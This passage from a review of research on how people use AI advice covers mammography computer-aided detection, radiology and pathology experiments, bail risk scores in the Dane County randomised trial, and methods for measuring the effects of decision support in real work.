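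The AI, a 2019 model trained on about 250,000 X-rays, was more accurate than 78 per cent of the radiologists in the experiment. Yet on average the radiologists did no better with its predictions than without them, even though they shifted their own probabilities towards those predictions. The clinical history did help them, so they were able to use information the AI lacked. They improved with the AI's predictions when it was confident and got worse when it was uncertain. The predictions also helped when the radiologists themselves were unsure and did harm when they were confident.

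More information should never hurt someone who uses it correctly. Correct use here means Bayesian updating, in which a person multiplies the odds they already hold by the strength of the new evidence. Agarwal and colleagues estimated that the radiologists departed from this standard in two ways. The radiologists gave the AI's opinion too little weight compared with their own reading ("automation neglect"), and they treated the two as independent, although both came largely from the same image ("signal dependence neglect").

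Giving an AI's output too little weight and mistaking it for independent evidence can have different effects. Suppose a radiologist puts the odds of pneumonia at 4 to 1 and reports it only above 5 to 1, and the AI's output alone would multiply the odds by four. If the AI detected something the radiologist missed, the correct odds are 16 to 1. A radiologist who gives the AI too little weight might stop at 8 to 1, but would still correctly report pneumonia. If the AI only picked up the same shadow the radiologist saw, it adds no new evidence and the odds should stay at 4 to 1. A radiologist who treats it as an independent opinion and again moves to 8 to 1 would report pneumonia without enough evidence.

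Agarwal and colleagues show that automation neglect alone would waste part of the AI's value but never make assistance harmful. Double-counting can make it harmful. Telling radiologists to trust the AI more would therefore be a poor remedy, since they would give more weight to evidence they have already counted.

They conclude that a hospital should use the AI's prediction to send most cases either to the AI alone or to a radiologist who does not see the AI's output, and few to a radiologist with AI assistance. This reasoning depends on radiologists continuing to make these errors. If they combined the two sources correctly, assisted reading would be best for many more patients. The proposal also relies on agreement with five experts as the measure of a good diagnosis, and does not specify who is responsible for the cases that no human reads.

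An older trial similarly found that physicians gained little from a language model that outperformed them. Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, gave 50 physicians complex written cases, with or without access to GPT-4. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a critical review of AI in diagnosis, reports a median score of 76 per cent with the model and 74 per cent without it. The model alone scored 92 per cent. The physicians may have asked it poor questions or dismissed correct suggestions that contradicted their first impression, but the trial did not test either explanation. Stronger models have since replaced GPT-4, which would widen the gap between the model alone and physicians using it if they still used the advice in the same way.

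### Following the advice that fits

People may also accept advice about one person and reject the same advice about another. In *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making*, Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2023) describe one form of this, which they call selective adherence, in which people follow advice more readily when it matches a stereotype about the person's group. They ran three survey experiments in the Netherlands, in which participants received a prediction about teachers from either an algorithm or a human expert and decided about the teachers' contracts.

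In the first experiment, with 605 participants, people followed the algorithm no more than the human expert. The second, with 904, found the same. It also found that participants were more likely to follow a negative prediction about a teacher from an ethnic minority, whether the advice came from an algorithm or an expert. The third, with 1,345 civil servants, found no such selective adherence. It took place soon after the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the authorities relied on a discriminatory algorithm to look for fraud. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest that the scandal made officials more alert to discrimination. That is plausible, but civil servants may also differ from the public in other ways, and the experiment cannot separate the two explanations.

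*Disparate Interactions* (Green and Chen, 2019) found a racial difference in how people used risk scores. Several hundred online workers read descriptions of real defendants and estimated the chance that each would miss trial or be arrested before it. Some also saw an algorithm's estimate, but they were still less accurate than the algorithm and could not tell how accurate they or the algorithm were. Seeing the score also raised their estimates more for black defendants and lowered them more for white defendants. A court that checked only the algorithm for bias would miss this effect, which arises when people decide how much of the score to accept, though the study did not test judges.

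How much users know about AI also seems to affect how they treat its advice. Horowitz and Kahn (2024), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, gave 9,000 adults in nine countries a simulated military task of identifying aircraft, with advice from an AI or a human analyst. People with the least experience of AI were slightly averse to its advice. Those with a little knowledge were the most prone to over-reliance, which levelled off among the best informed. If the same holds for soldiers, a short introduction to AI could worsen their reliance before further training improves it.

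### Are people with AI better than either alone?

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) is a meta-analysis of 370 effects from 106 experiments. Each experiment reported how well people alone, the AI alone and the two together performed. The analysis covers work published from 2020 to mid-2023, so it provides little evidence about language models.

On average, people with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone. But they fell short of complementarity, doing 0.23 standard deviations worse on average than either the person or the AI alone, whichever was better. Results varied a great deal between experiments.

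Results depended heavily on whether people or the AI were more accurate alone. The combination tended to beat both when people were more accurate, but adding a person tended to lower performance when the AI was. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust themselves. On average, combinations did worse than the better of the two alone when the task was to choose between options, which is what decision support is for. They did better at creating content, such as text or images, though few of the experiments involved that. Explanations of the AI's advice made no measurable difference on average.

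The better of the two is the right comparison only if an organisation could hand the decision to the AI and knows beforehand that the AI is better. The same conditions apply when the result is quoted, as it often is, as evidence that people should leave decisions to AI.

### Where the experiments agree and conflict

In nearly all of these experiments, people moved towards the advice, and they did so much too readily when it was bad. The pathologists moved about halfway towards the AI, which is too far when it is badly wrong and not far enough when it is much better than they are. *Human Trust in AI* (Irlenbusch, 2026), a survey of economic experiments, also reports that people underuse good systems and over-rely on poor ones. It adds that people who refuse advice may not be misjudging its accuracy, since some object to a machine deciding at all.

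The experiments conflict on whether advice has more influence when it comes from a machine. Logg and colleagues found that people gave more weight to an estimate when they thought an algorithm had produced it. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc found no such difference, and Sánchez describes an experiment in which the same wrong advice harmed physicians' accuracy about equally whether they thought it came from an AI or a human expert. Part of what researchers call automation bias may therefore be a general tendency to follow confident advice too readily, which would remain if an organisation replaced its software with a human adviser.

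The experiments also disagree about experience. It fully protected senior readers against false aneurysm alarms but only partly against wrong mammogram grades, and more experienced pathologists relied less on the AI. In the experiments by Vinas and colleagues, physicians were misled by the false labels much as lay people had been in an earlier version of the task. One explanation that fits all four results is that experience protects people only where it lets them check the advice. A senior radiologist can look at the marked artery and see that it is normal, but a BI-RADS grade is harder to check, and medical training doesn't help with an invented disease. If this is right, years in the job are a poor guide to who will catch an error.

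## Why may laboratory results fail in real caseloads?

Radiologists took part in many of the experiments on wrong advice, and their daily work is the best check on how well those experiments predict behaviour on the job. In 1998 the US Food and Drug Administration approved computer-aided detection (CAD) for mammography, software that marks suspicious areas on a breast X-ray for the radiologist to examine. By 2008 US radiologists used it for 74 per cent of screening mammograms under Medicare, the public insurance scheme for older people. Researchers could then compare the benefits expected from the early studies with the results for hundreds of thousands of women.

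### The promise and the record of computer-aided detection

Early estimates of the benefits of computer-aided detection (CAD) were very optimistic. *Modern Breast Cancer Detection*, a review of the technology, cites a study from 2000 in which radiologists missed 21 per cent of cancers and CAD could have cut those misses by 77 per cent. Brem, Baum and colleagues (2003), in *Improvement in sensitivity of screening mammography with computer-aided detection*, estimated that CAD would raise radiologists' sensitivity from 75.4 to 91.4 per cent. They reviewed mammograms that other radiologists had passed as normal or benign 9 to 24 months before a cancer diagnosis, and judged that 123 of these cancers had warranted a further check at the time. They calculated that the software would have helped radiologists catch 80 of the 123, based on how often it marked missed cancers.

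No radiologist used the software to produce that figure. The calculation in effect assumed that a radiologist would act on every mark that fell on a missed cancer, and it left out the healthy women whose mammograms the software would also have marked. In *Comparison of standard and double reading and computer-aided detection (CAD)*, also from 2003, 19 radiologists read a difficult set of 120 cases with the software. With CAD, they caught 42.1 per cent of the cancers, up from 32.2 per cent, but they also recalled 23.9 per cent of the women without cancer for further tests, up from 16.9 per cent.

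The Breast Cancer Surveillance Consortium, a federally funded network that links US mammogram records to cancer registries, later supplied data from ordinary practice. An analysis published in 2007 covered 43 facilities from 1998 to 2002. At the seven that introduced CAD during that time, specificity fell from 90.2 to 87.2 per cent and the biopsy rate rose by about a fifth. Radiologists there found 4.15 cancers per 1,000 mammograms before the change and 4.20 after. Sensitivity rose from 80.4 to 84.0 per cent, but only 156 of the women screened with CAD had cancer, so the increase could easily be due to chance.

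*The message matters* (Patterson and Kunar, 2024) cites a later, larger comparison, published in 2015, that found no improvement in sensitivity, specificity or cancer detection with CAD. It covered 625,625 digital mammograms from 2003 to 2009. Sensitivity was 85.3 per cent with CAD and 87.3 per cent without, and radiologists found 4.1 cancers per 1,000 women either way. Among the 107 radiologists who sometimes read with CAD and sometimes without, sensitivity was 83.3 per cent with it and 89.6 per cent without. CAD was not assigned at random in either analysis, so radiologists may have used it for harder cases.

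Much of the disappointment with CAD comes from the number of false marks it makes for each extra cancer it could find. If CAD raised sensitivity by a fifth, it would find about one extra cancer per 1,000 women screened. To benefit from that one correct mark, radiologists would have to dismiss 2,000 to 4,000 false ones.

Some laboratory results for CAD matched those from clinical practice, so the story often told of laboratory promise and clinical failure is too simple. The 19 radiologists' extra recalls foreshadowed the drop in specificity at the seven facilities. *CAD with digital mammo doesn't improve radiologist performance* (Yee, 2014) describes a later reader study that found CAD had no significant effect on how radiologists read digital mammograms, much as the 2015 analysis found in practice. Brem and colleagues' estimate was a calculation, so it provides little evidence about experiments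 in which people use a tool.

Some studies in working clinics were favourable. Freer and Ulissey reported that CAD increased the number of cancers found by 19.5 per cent. The radiologist in their study recorded a reading, then looked at the CAD marks and could revise it. Every cancer added at the second look therefore counts as a gain from CAD. This design cannot reveal cancers that radiologists overlook because they have come to expect the software to catch them, which is one possible reason for the lower sensitivity among the 107 radiologists. *Computer-Aided Detection for Breast Cancer Screening in Clinical Settings*, a scoping review, also describes conflicting clinical results, so conducting studies in clinics was not enough to settle the question.

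### The same radiologists in the clinic and the laboratory

A more direct test is to have the same people read the same cases in the clinic and in the laboratory. In *The "laboratory" effect*, Gur, Bandos and colleagues (2008) asked nine experienced radiologists to re-read mammograms that each had already read in the clinic, along with a common set that was new to them. The researchers compared the laboratory recommendations with the original clinical ones. On average, the radiologists performed better in the clinic and differed less from one another there.

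Soh, Lee and colleagues (2013), in *Screening Mammography*, note that Gur and colleagues' radiologists had CAD in the clinic but not in the laboratory, which complicates the comparison. In their own study, they kept the information available in the two settings as similar as they could. Ten expert readers in New South Wales each re-read 200 mammograms from their own past work. Agreement between test and clinic was 0.72 to 0.73 on a scale from 0 to 1. Another group of readers reached only 0.77 when they took the same test twice, so most of the disagreement was ordinary inconsistency. Where individual readers' accuracy differed significantly between test and clinic, it was higher in the test, the opposite of what Gur and colleagues found.

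The match was better for the group than for individuals, and in 6 of 15 comparisons agreement was below the level Soh and colleagues consider acceptable. A hospital could therefore learn more from such a test about its radiologists as a group than about any one of them.

Where the reading takes place seems to matter little. *Radiologist Self-training* compared 562 readings of test mammograms by 335 Australian radiologists, some at workshops and some at their own clinics, and found no significant difference in performance. But all of these comparisons measure how well people read images without isolating how they respond to advice, so they are indirect evidence about reliance.

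### When a small change of task reverses the result

Results can fail to carry over even between two online experiments. In *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI*, Buçinca and colleagues (2020) showed people 24 photographs of meals, with a simulated AI's explanation of its judgment about the fat content. The explanation either showed four similar meals or listed the ingredients the AI had recognised. In a proxy task, a simplified stand-in for real use, 183 people predicted the AI's decision. In the actual decision task, 102 people judged the fat content themselves, most of them with the AI's recommendation and an explanation on screen.

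In the proxy task, 62 per cent of people preferred the AI that showed similar plates, whereas 63 per cent in the actual task preferred the one that listed ingredients. But when the AI's recommendation was wrong, people in the actual task answered correctly 63 per cent of the time with similar plates and only 48 per cent with ingredient lists. A designer who asked users in the actual task which version they preferred or trusted would have picked the one with which they made more mistakes when the AI was wrong. The proxy task did not reveal this difference, because people predicted the AI's decisions equally well with either explanation.

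Buçinca and colleagues then had 11 people do the actual task while thinking aloud, and eight preferred the similar plates, as in the proxy task. Talking may have made them examine the explanations more closely than people do when they just want to decide. Eleven people, most of them graduate students, are too few to establish this, but it is plausible and would apply to many experiments that ask participants to comment on advice as they go. Even the actual task was a ten-minute job for online workers, whose answers didn't affect anyone's diet.

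### Rare cancers

Three or four of every 1,000 women screened in North America have breast cancer, according to *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception*, whereas a standard laboratory search task has a target in half of the trials. People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rarer, which researchers call the prevalence effect. *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers* describes an experiment by Wolfe and colleagues in which people missed 7 per cent of targets when half of the trials contained one, 16 per cent when a tenth did, and 30 per cent when one in a hundred did.

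Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, looked for the effect in a hospital. Over nine months they added 50 mammograms with known cancers and 50 without to the normal work of 14 radiologists, slowly enough that cancers still made up only about 1 per cent of cases. The radiologists missed 30 per cent of the added cancers. Nine months after that phase ended, six of the radiologists read all 100 cases in a single session of about three hours and missed 12 per cent. All six found seven of the 15 cancers that the practice had missed in daily work.

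The two conditions differed in more than prevalence, since one was real work and the other was obviously a test. Evans and colleagues argue that motivation can't explain the gap, because radiologists should try harder when they believe a real patient is waiting. A shift in threshold is a more likely explanation. When cancer is rare, people want stronger evidence before they report it, so they miss more cancers and raise fewer false alarms. The false alarm rate was lower in the clinic (20 per cent, against 27 per cent in the test), although this difference could be due to chance.

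Radiologists did worse in the clinic than in the laboratory in Evans and colleagues' study but better in Gur and colleagues' study, so adding or subtracting a standard amount cannot correct laboratory figures.

When the condition a system looks for is rare, a larger share of its alerts are also false, and Parasuraman and Riley traced disuse to false alerts. Patterson and Kunar had 152 non-experts look for simulated cancers in 300 images each. A tenth of the images contained a cancer, and a computer message about each image was right two times in three. This meant that 20 of every 110 "cancer" messages were correct, or 18 per cent. If half of the images had contained a cancer, 67 per cent of the same software's "cancer" messages would have been correct. In a clinic where four women in 1,000 have cancer, only 0.8 per cent would be. A habit of believing the message could therefore be sensible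 when half of the images contain a cancer but disastrous in the clinic.

### How often the advice is wrong

Experimenters plant many errors because a short session would otherwise contain too few to study. If the average effect on people's accuracy is the question, the share of wrong advice matters as much as how people react to it:

change in accuracy = (share of advice that is right × gain from right advice) − (share that is wrong × loss from wrong advice)

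Software can lower accuracy in one setting and raise it in another, even when people respond to its advice in the same way, because the share of wrong advice differs. Suppose wrong advice lowers accuracy by 60 points in the cases it touches, and right advice raises it by 5 points in the rest. When 30 per cent of the advice is wrong, as in the main part of Dratsch and colleagues' mammogram experiment, wrong advice lowers overall accuracy by 0.30 × 60 = 18 points and right advice raises it by 0.70 × 5 = 3.5 points, for a net loss of 14.5 points. When 2 per cent is wrong, the loss is 1.2 points and the gain is 4.9, for a net gain of 3.7 points. The software breaks even when about 7.7 per cent of its advice is wrong.

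But people's habits probably change with the AI's error rate. Patterson and Kunar cite earlier work in which people over-relied on CAD less when researchers described it as more fallible. Some participants who thought aloud in Buçinca and colleagues' study also trusted the AI less after an error that did not fit its other errors. Someone who meets a wrong recommendation once in 50 cases may therefore check less than someone who meets one in every three or four. If wrong advice then lowered accuracy on the affected cases by 90 points instead of 60, a 2 per cent error rate would lower overall accuracy by 1.8 points. The overall loss could not exceed 2 points, because accuracy on the affected cases can't fall by more than 100.

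That ceiling is less reassuring when the cases that matter are rare. Suppose 40 of 10,000 women have cancer and the software wrongly clears eight of them. Those eight are only 0.08 per cent of the caseload. If radiologists become 60 percentage points less likely to catch those cancers, about five more women are wrongly cleared. Overall accuracy falls by about 0.05 points, too little for any audit to detect, but sensitivity falls by 12 points. An experiment with many planted misses exaggerates how often this happens, but it may give a reasonable idea of the danger to a woman whose cancer the software has missed.

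### Stakes, pay and participants

The lack of real consequences probably affects how participants behave, but there is little direct evidence. Soh and colleagues looked for this effect in their own results. Under Australian standards, screening services should recall no more than 10 per cent of women at a first screening and 5 per cent at later ones, so readers may apply a stricter threshold for recall at work than in a test with no target. If so, they should have raised more false alarms in the test, but they did not. Legal liability could also change behaviour, but these comparisons did not measure it.

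*Incentive-Tuning* (Kaur, Salimzadeh and Gadiraju, 2026), a review of 97 studies of AI-assisted decisions by crowd workers, warns that money can become the workers' main motive instead of the importance of the decision. Of the 88 papers that described payment, 41 mentioned a basic fee and no bonus. A worker on a fixed fee earns more per hour by finishing quickly, and accepting the AI's answer is often the quickest way to finish. A bonus for accuracy should help, but if it is the same for every correct answer, a worker loses as much for an unnecessary recall as for a missed cancer.

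Patterson and Kunar defend the use of non-experts by arguing that all humans share the same basic principles of visual search and that clinicians have behaved similarly in earlier studies. This argument is fair for experiments on where people look, but weaker for experiments on reliance on advice, where expertise sometimes protects people, as it did the senior readers in the aneurysm experiment.

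### Missing facts, time and colleagues

Experiments also often leave out information that people would have in real cases. When Soh and colleagues removed the women's earlier mammograms from the test, agreement with the clinic fell to 0.69. In an older comparison they discuss, readers in the clinic also had ultrasound and magnified images, which the test left out.

The drop was modest, but missing facts could matter more in studies of advice. A short written case usually gives participants no information that the system lacks, so overriding the system will look less useful than it may be in a courtroom. Tidy cases could also make people look better than they are, because real files have missing pages and contradictions that make a wrong recommendation harder to spot.

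Laboratory sessions are also short. Buçinca and colleagues' sessions lasted about seven to ten minutes, and Patterson and Kunar's about half an hour. People may change how they use a tool over months, but unfamiliarity does not seem to explain CAD's poor record. Excluding the first three months after each facility introduced CAD made little difference to the 2007 results, and excluding each radiologist's first year of using it made little difference to the 2015 results.

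Finally, most laboratory participants work alone, while professionals follow a procedure that determines what the software replaces. In England, two readers normally examine each mammogram. *Single reading with computer-aided detection for screening mammography* (Gilbert, Astley and colleagues, 2008) therefore reports a trial with 31,057 women at three centres that tested whether one reader with CAD could match two readers. The American analyses compared reading with CAD to reading without it. These are different tests, because a tool could replace a second reader well and still not help a radiologist who never had one. Patterson and Kunar cite pooled results that show no significant difference in cancer detection between one reader with CAD and two readers.

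There is less evidence on queues. In the pathology experiment by Rosbach and colleagues, a ten-second countdown worsened harmful switches towards the AI's estimate, but a countdown only crudely imitates a waiting room that fills up over a whole shift.

### Can the effects only be measured in deployment?

Deployment means that the people whose job is to make the decisions use the system on live cases, with real consequences. The strong claim is that only studying deployment can show how decision support affects decisions. A weaker claim is that the size of the net effect in a particular institution, and sometimes its direction, has to be measured in real use, either there or somewhere very similar.

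The evidence fits the weaker claim much better. A laboratory study can estimate how much people gain from right advice and lose from wrong advice, but not how often the software will be wrong on one hospital's patients or what a second reader there will catch. In the worked example, changing only the error rate turned a large loss into a gain. If users also adjust to the error rate, the laboratory estimates of gain and loss may also be wrong.

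The prevalence effect is evidence against the strong claim. Researchers first measured it with artificial targets, and Evans and colleagues then found it among radiologists at work. The hospital result has confounds, but the laboratory results had correctly suggested what to look for. Researchers can also run experiments in a laboratory that they couldn't run with a deployed system. Patterson and Kunar compared four ways of wording and showing a CAD message, and found fewer misses when the message was definite and appeared only for suspected cancers. Running a clinical trial of every wording would cost far too much, and no hospital could deliberately give false all-clears for real patients to test whether its doctors noticed.

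In laboratory studies, researchers also know the right answer for each case. In practice, people learn it late, if at all, and important cases are rare. The 2007 analysis estimated that a study would need about 750,000 mammograms to measure CAD's effect on sensitivity reliably.

A result from one real workplace may also not hold at another. Specificity fell with CAD in the 2007 analysis but not in the 2015 analysis. Between the two, clinics had moved from film to digital images, and the later study drew on a different set of facilities. A hospital that relies on another hospital's results has to ask whether the patients, software and staff are similar enough, as it would with a laboratory study.

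Researchers can also run controlled tests within real work. Evans and colleagues planted known cases with fictitious names among real ones and blocked them from producing official reports. They suggest that hospitals could do this routinely to audit their readers. The method keeps the true workload and low prevalence, and the right answers for the planted cases are known. If a hospital also attached wrong software recommendations to planted cases, it could see how its radiologists respond without endangering anyone, although planting many errors would again make the caseload unrealistic.

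To support the strong claim, researchers would have to test many tools in both settings and find that laboratory results bore no relation to results in use. Some reader studies of CAD found the extra recalls or lack of benefit later seen in use, which counts somewhat against that claim. To test the weaker claim, researchers would combine laboratory estimates of how people respond to right and wrong advice with the site's own error rates, publish a prediction before the tool goes live, and compare it with what happens. If such predictions came close at site after site, institutions could reasonably stop measuring every similar tool for themselves. None of the mammography studies did this, so the case for the weaker claim rests more on known differences between experiments and work, and on the uneven record of CAD, than on any direct test of prediction.

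## How can the effect of AI advice be measured in real work?

The most direct way to measure the effect of advice in a particular court or hospital is to show it in a random half of real cases. Dane County, Wisconsin, did this at bail hearings from 2017 to 2019. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2020) describes it as the first randomised trial of how algorithmic risk scores affect judges' decisions in a real court.

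### The Dane County trial

The county tested the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), which uses a defendant's age and criminal history to rate the risk of a missed court date and of a new crime, each from 1 to 6. It also flags a raised risk of violent crime. A fixed formula combines these ratings with other information, such as the charges, and recommends either a signature bond, which is a promise to return to court, or cash bail, which the defendant must deposit before release. The choice between them doesn't fully determine who is released, because some defendants pay the bail and some with signature bonds stay in jail at the request of another authority.

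A court employee numbered the cases in order of arrival. Clerks calculated the PSA for every case but gave the judge the printout only if the case number was even. Prosecutors did not know which number was next, so they couldn't choose whether the judge would get the printout for a case. With or without it, the judge had a police officer's sworn account of the incident and sometimes heard from the lawyers about the defendant's job, family or record.

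The clerks also calculated the recommendations that were hidden from the judge, so researchers could count how often the judge's decisions matched them. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) reports the counts below, which cover 1,891 defendants from the trial's first year.

| | Recommendation hidden | Recommendation shown |
|---|---|---|
| PSA and judge both chose a signature bond | 510 | 543 |
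| PSA and judge both chose cash bail | 149 | 173 |
| PSA recommended cash bail, judge gave a signature bond | 195 | 162 |
| PSA recommended a signature bond, judge imposed cash bail | 89 | 70 |
| Total cases | 943 | 948 |
| Agreement rate | 69.9% | 75.5% |

The judge's decisions matched the PSA recommendation 70 per cent of the time when the judge had not seen it. Showing the recommendation raised agreement by only 5.6 percentage points (standard error 2.0). This means it changed about one decision in 18, or somewhat more if the printout also pushed some decisions away from the recommendation.

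The printout affected who got cash bail but made the judge neither harsher nor more lenient overall, since the judge gave 705 signature bonds in each half. When the PSA recommended cash bail, the judge imposed it in 43 per cent of cases with the recommendation hidden and 52 per cent with it shown. When the PSA recommended a signature bond, the judge imposed cash bail in 15 per cent of cases with the recommendation hidden and 11 per cent with it shown. A study that compared only the overall bail rates would have found no effect.

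### Comparing errors that nobody can see

It is harder to tell whether the changed decisions were better. If a defendant gets a signature bond and commits a new crime, the court can count the decision as a miss. But if the judge imposes bail, nobody finds out what the defendant would have done on a signature bond. Needless bail for someone who would have stayed out of trouble looks the same in the records as justified bail. The judge's decisions therefore determine which outcomes researchers can see, which is called the selective labels problem.

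Ben-Michael and colleagues prove that a randomised trial can still measure how advice changes the error rate. Suppose a court has these results for every 1,000 defendants:

| | Without advice | With advice |
|---|---|---|
| Released | 700 | 650 |
| Released and reoffended (misses) | 140 | 115 |
| Released and did not reoffend | 560 | 535 |
| Restricted | 300 | 350 |
| Restricted needlessly | G − 560 | G − 535 |

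G is the number of defendants who would not reoffend if released. Nobody knows G, but because the court divided defendants at random, it is the same in both columns, apart from chance. Each of these G people was either released or needlessly restricted, which gives the last row. Subtracting one column from the other removes the unknown:

change in needless restrictions = (G − 535) − (G − 560) = 25

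The advice led to 25 fewer misses and 25 more needless restrictions, so the judge made the same total number of errors with advice as without it. That total is unknown because nobody knows how many of the 300 people restricted without advice would have reoffended. It could be anywhere from 140, if all of them would have, to 440, if none would have.

On balance, the advice led the judge to restrict 50 more people, half of whom would have reoffended. If a miss does twice as much harm as a needless restriction, preventing 25 misses is worth 25 additional needless restrictions. The advice also carried some information. Only a fifth of the people released without advice reoffended, so restricting 50 of them at random would have prevented about 10 offences.

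The derivation depends on three assumptions:

- Chance alone determines which cases come with advice.
- The advice affects defendants only through the judge's decision. This would fail if the judge told defendants their scores and they behaved differently as a result, or if the score also changed the conditions of release and the researchers recorded only the bail.
- Advice in one case does not affect decisions in others.

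The method also defines a correct decision narrowly. It counts bail as correct if the defendant would have offended on a signature bond, even if the defendant pays the bail and offends anyway. Imai and colleagues tried to separate these "risky" cases from "preventable" ones, in which bail would stop the offence. To get exact estimates, they had to assume that their data included everything that influenced both the judge and the defendant's later behaviour. They doubted this assumption because they had no record of what the lawyers said about a defendant's job or family, so they also tested how much their results depended on it.

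### What the trial found

In Imai and colleagues' data, 211 of the 705 defendants given signature bonds when the PSA was hidden committed a new crime, as did 202 of the 705 given them when it was shown. From these counts, the derivation gives a fall of 1.1 percentage points in misses and 0.7 points in needless restrictions. But with fewer than 1,000 cases in each half, chance could easily move the total by about seven points in either direction. Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2025) found no significant change in the judge's error rate in their published analysis of slightly updated data. The first-year results therefore rule out a very large benefit or harm, but not one of a few points.

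Griffin, Danser and colleagues (2024) report the results of the full trial in *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF*. They found that the PSA shifted decisions modestly towards its recommendations. Among defendants who scored 5 for the risk of a new crime, for example, 45 per cent received signature bonds with the PSA and 58 per cent without it. But 28 per cent of all defendants committed a new crime with the PSA and 27 per cent without it, a difference that could easily be chance. Missed court dates, violent crime, days in jail and measures of racial fairness did not change significantly either. The prosecution and defence also saw the printout, so the trial measured the effect of informing both sides as well as the judge.

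Griffin and colleagues offer two tentative explanations: the PSA did not separate high-risk from low-risk defendants well in Dane County, and bail deterred few people. They estimate that only about 5 per cent of defendants would misbehave on a signature bond but not on a low cash bail. If so, moving 13 of every 100 defendants from a signature bond to bail would prevent less than one offence, unless the tool was very good at finding the few people whom bail deters.

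### Would the algorithm have done better alone?

No defendant in the trial had their bail set by the PSA alone, but researchers can still use the data to put limits on how well it could have done. When the judge and the PSA agree, they make the same errors, so only the cases where they disagree affect the comparison. In the half of the trial where the recommendation was hidden from the judge, the judge released 195 people for whom the PSA recommended bail, and researchers can see what those people did. The judge also imposed bail on 89 people for whom the PSA recommended a signature bond, and researchers don't know what those people would have done if they had been given one.

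Suppose that 60 of the 195 people whom the judge released offended. Following the PSA would have avoided those 60 misses but needlessly restricted the other 135. It would also have released the 89 people whom the judge restricted, which would have removed 89 needless restrictions if none of them had offended, or added 89 misses if all of them had. Overall, the PSA would have made between 14 fewer and 164 more errors than the judge. It would have imposed at least 46 more needless restrictions (135 − 89).

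The real results were similar. Ben-Michael and colleagues found that the PSA alone would have imposed substantially more needless bail than the judge, with no significant difference in misses. They conclude that for new crimes the judge is preferable if needless bail is at least 1.78 times as bad as a miss. Below that ratio the data do not show which is preferable, but the PSA was not clearly preferable at any ratio they tested. They summarize their results by saying that the algorithm classified defendants worse than the judge, but the evidence supports this better for needless bail than for errors as a whole.

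They also had the language model Llama 3 decide the same cases from the PSA's inputs, and it too would have imposed more needless bail than the judge. This result is weak evidence about current models, which are far more capable, or about what a model could do with the police account and the lawyers' arguments. But researchers could test a newer model on the same cases without running another trial, because they only need its recommendation for each one.

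### Measuring without a randomised trial

Many offices cannot or will not randomise, but they can still run the software in silent mode, recording its output on live cases without showing it to the decision-maker. The Dane County clerks in effect did this for half of the cases. An office that does it for every case before launch learns how often its staff would agree with the software anyway, and gets some idea of how often the software is wrong on local cases. Because of selective labels, the office can count errors only in cases where the outcome is visible. Silent mode also cannot show how advice affects decisions, since nobody receives any. If the office later turns the display on and compares the two periods, it has to assume that nothing else, such as the staff or the mix of cases, changed.

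A staggered roll-out offers a better comparison, because offices that have the tool can be compared with offices still waiting for it. Suppose one county adopts a tool and its detention rate falls from 40 to 34 per cent, while the rate in a county still waiting for the tool falls from 38 to 36 per cent. The estimated effect is a fall of 4 percentage points, the first county's 6 minus the second's 2. This assumes that both rates would have fallen by the same amount without the tool. If the first county adopted it because a new chief judge wanted to jail fewer people, part of the 4-point fall is due to the judge. The estimate also assumes that staff in the waiting county don't change their decisions in anticipation of the tool.

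Other studies compare cases just above and just below a cut-off in the tool's score. If a tool recommends bail at 60 points out of 100, defendants who score 59 and 61 are probably much alike but receive different recommendations. Any jump in the bail rate between them is the effect of the recommendation, provided that nobody alters scores to move defendants across the cut-off and no other rule changes there. The result applies only to defendants near the cut-off. It also misses any effect the tool has on both sides of it, for example if judges study every file less closely once they have a score. The method works poorly for a coarse rating such as the PSA's, because people who score 3 and 4 out of 6 may differ considerably.

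Differences between judges can help with selective labels by giving researchers some information about defendants whom a strict judge jailed. In courts that assign cases more or less at random, strict and lenient judges see similar defendants. Suppose a lenient judge releases 800 of 1,000 defendants and 176 of those released reoffend, while a strict judge releases 700 of 1,000 and 140 reoffend. The lenient judge releases 100 more defendants and 36 more reoffend, so about 36 per cent of the defendants on whom the judges differ would reoffend if released. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang used such differences in a study of judges who overrule a bail algorithm.

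This method assumes that judges affect reoffending only through the decision to release. It also assumes that the lenient judge would release everyone the strict judge releases, which is doubtful if one judge worries most about drug charges and the other about missed court dates. If every judge has the same tool, researchers cannot use differences in leniency to measure the tool's effect.

### How a trial can change what it measures

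Randomising cases avoids most of these problems, but it creates an unusual working situation. The Dane County judge saw a score in every second case, whereas a judge in a county that has fully adopted the PSA sees one in every case. Raji and Liu (2025), in *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind*, argue that this could change how the judge responds. They describe three ways in which earlier cases might affect later ones:

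- **Treatment exposure:** the judge follows the advice more often after seeing it in a larger share of cases. A judge who sees it only occasionally may ignore it in order to treat all defendants consistently.
- **Capacity constraint:** the judge can act on only so many warnings, and responds less as the share of "high risk" results grows.
- **Low trust:** the judge sees the tool make mistakes and follows it less.

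Any of these would break the assumption that advice in one case does not affect decisions in others. Suppose that in 20 of every 100 cases a tool recommends bail for a defendant the judge would otherwise release without bail, and that it agrees with the judge in the rest. If the judge follows 60 per cent of these recommendations when the tool advises on every case, full adoption adds 12 bail decisions per 100 cases. If the judge follows only 40 per cent when the tool advises on half of the cases, the trial measures an effect of 8 per 100 and understates the effect of full adoption by a third. A capacity constraint would instead make the trial overstate the effect. If the judge follows 40 per cent of the recommendations in the trial but only 30 per cent when twice as many arrive, full adoption adds 6 bail decisions per 100 cases, not 8.

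The low-trust model is more plausible for a hospital alarm that staff can check within minutes than for bail hearings, where a judge rarely learns how one defendant behaved before deciding the next case.

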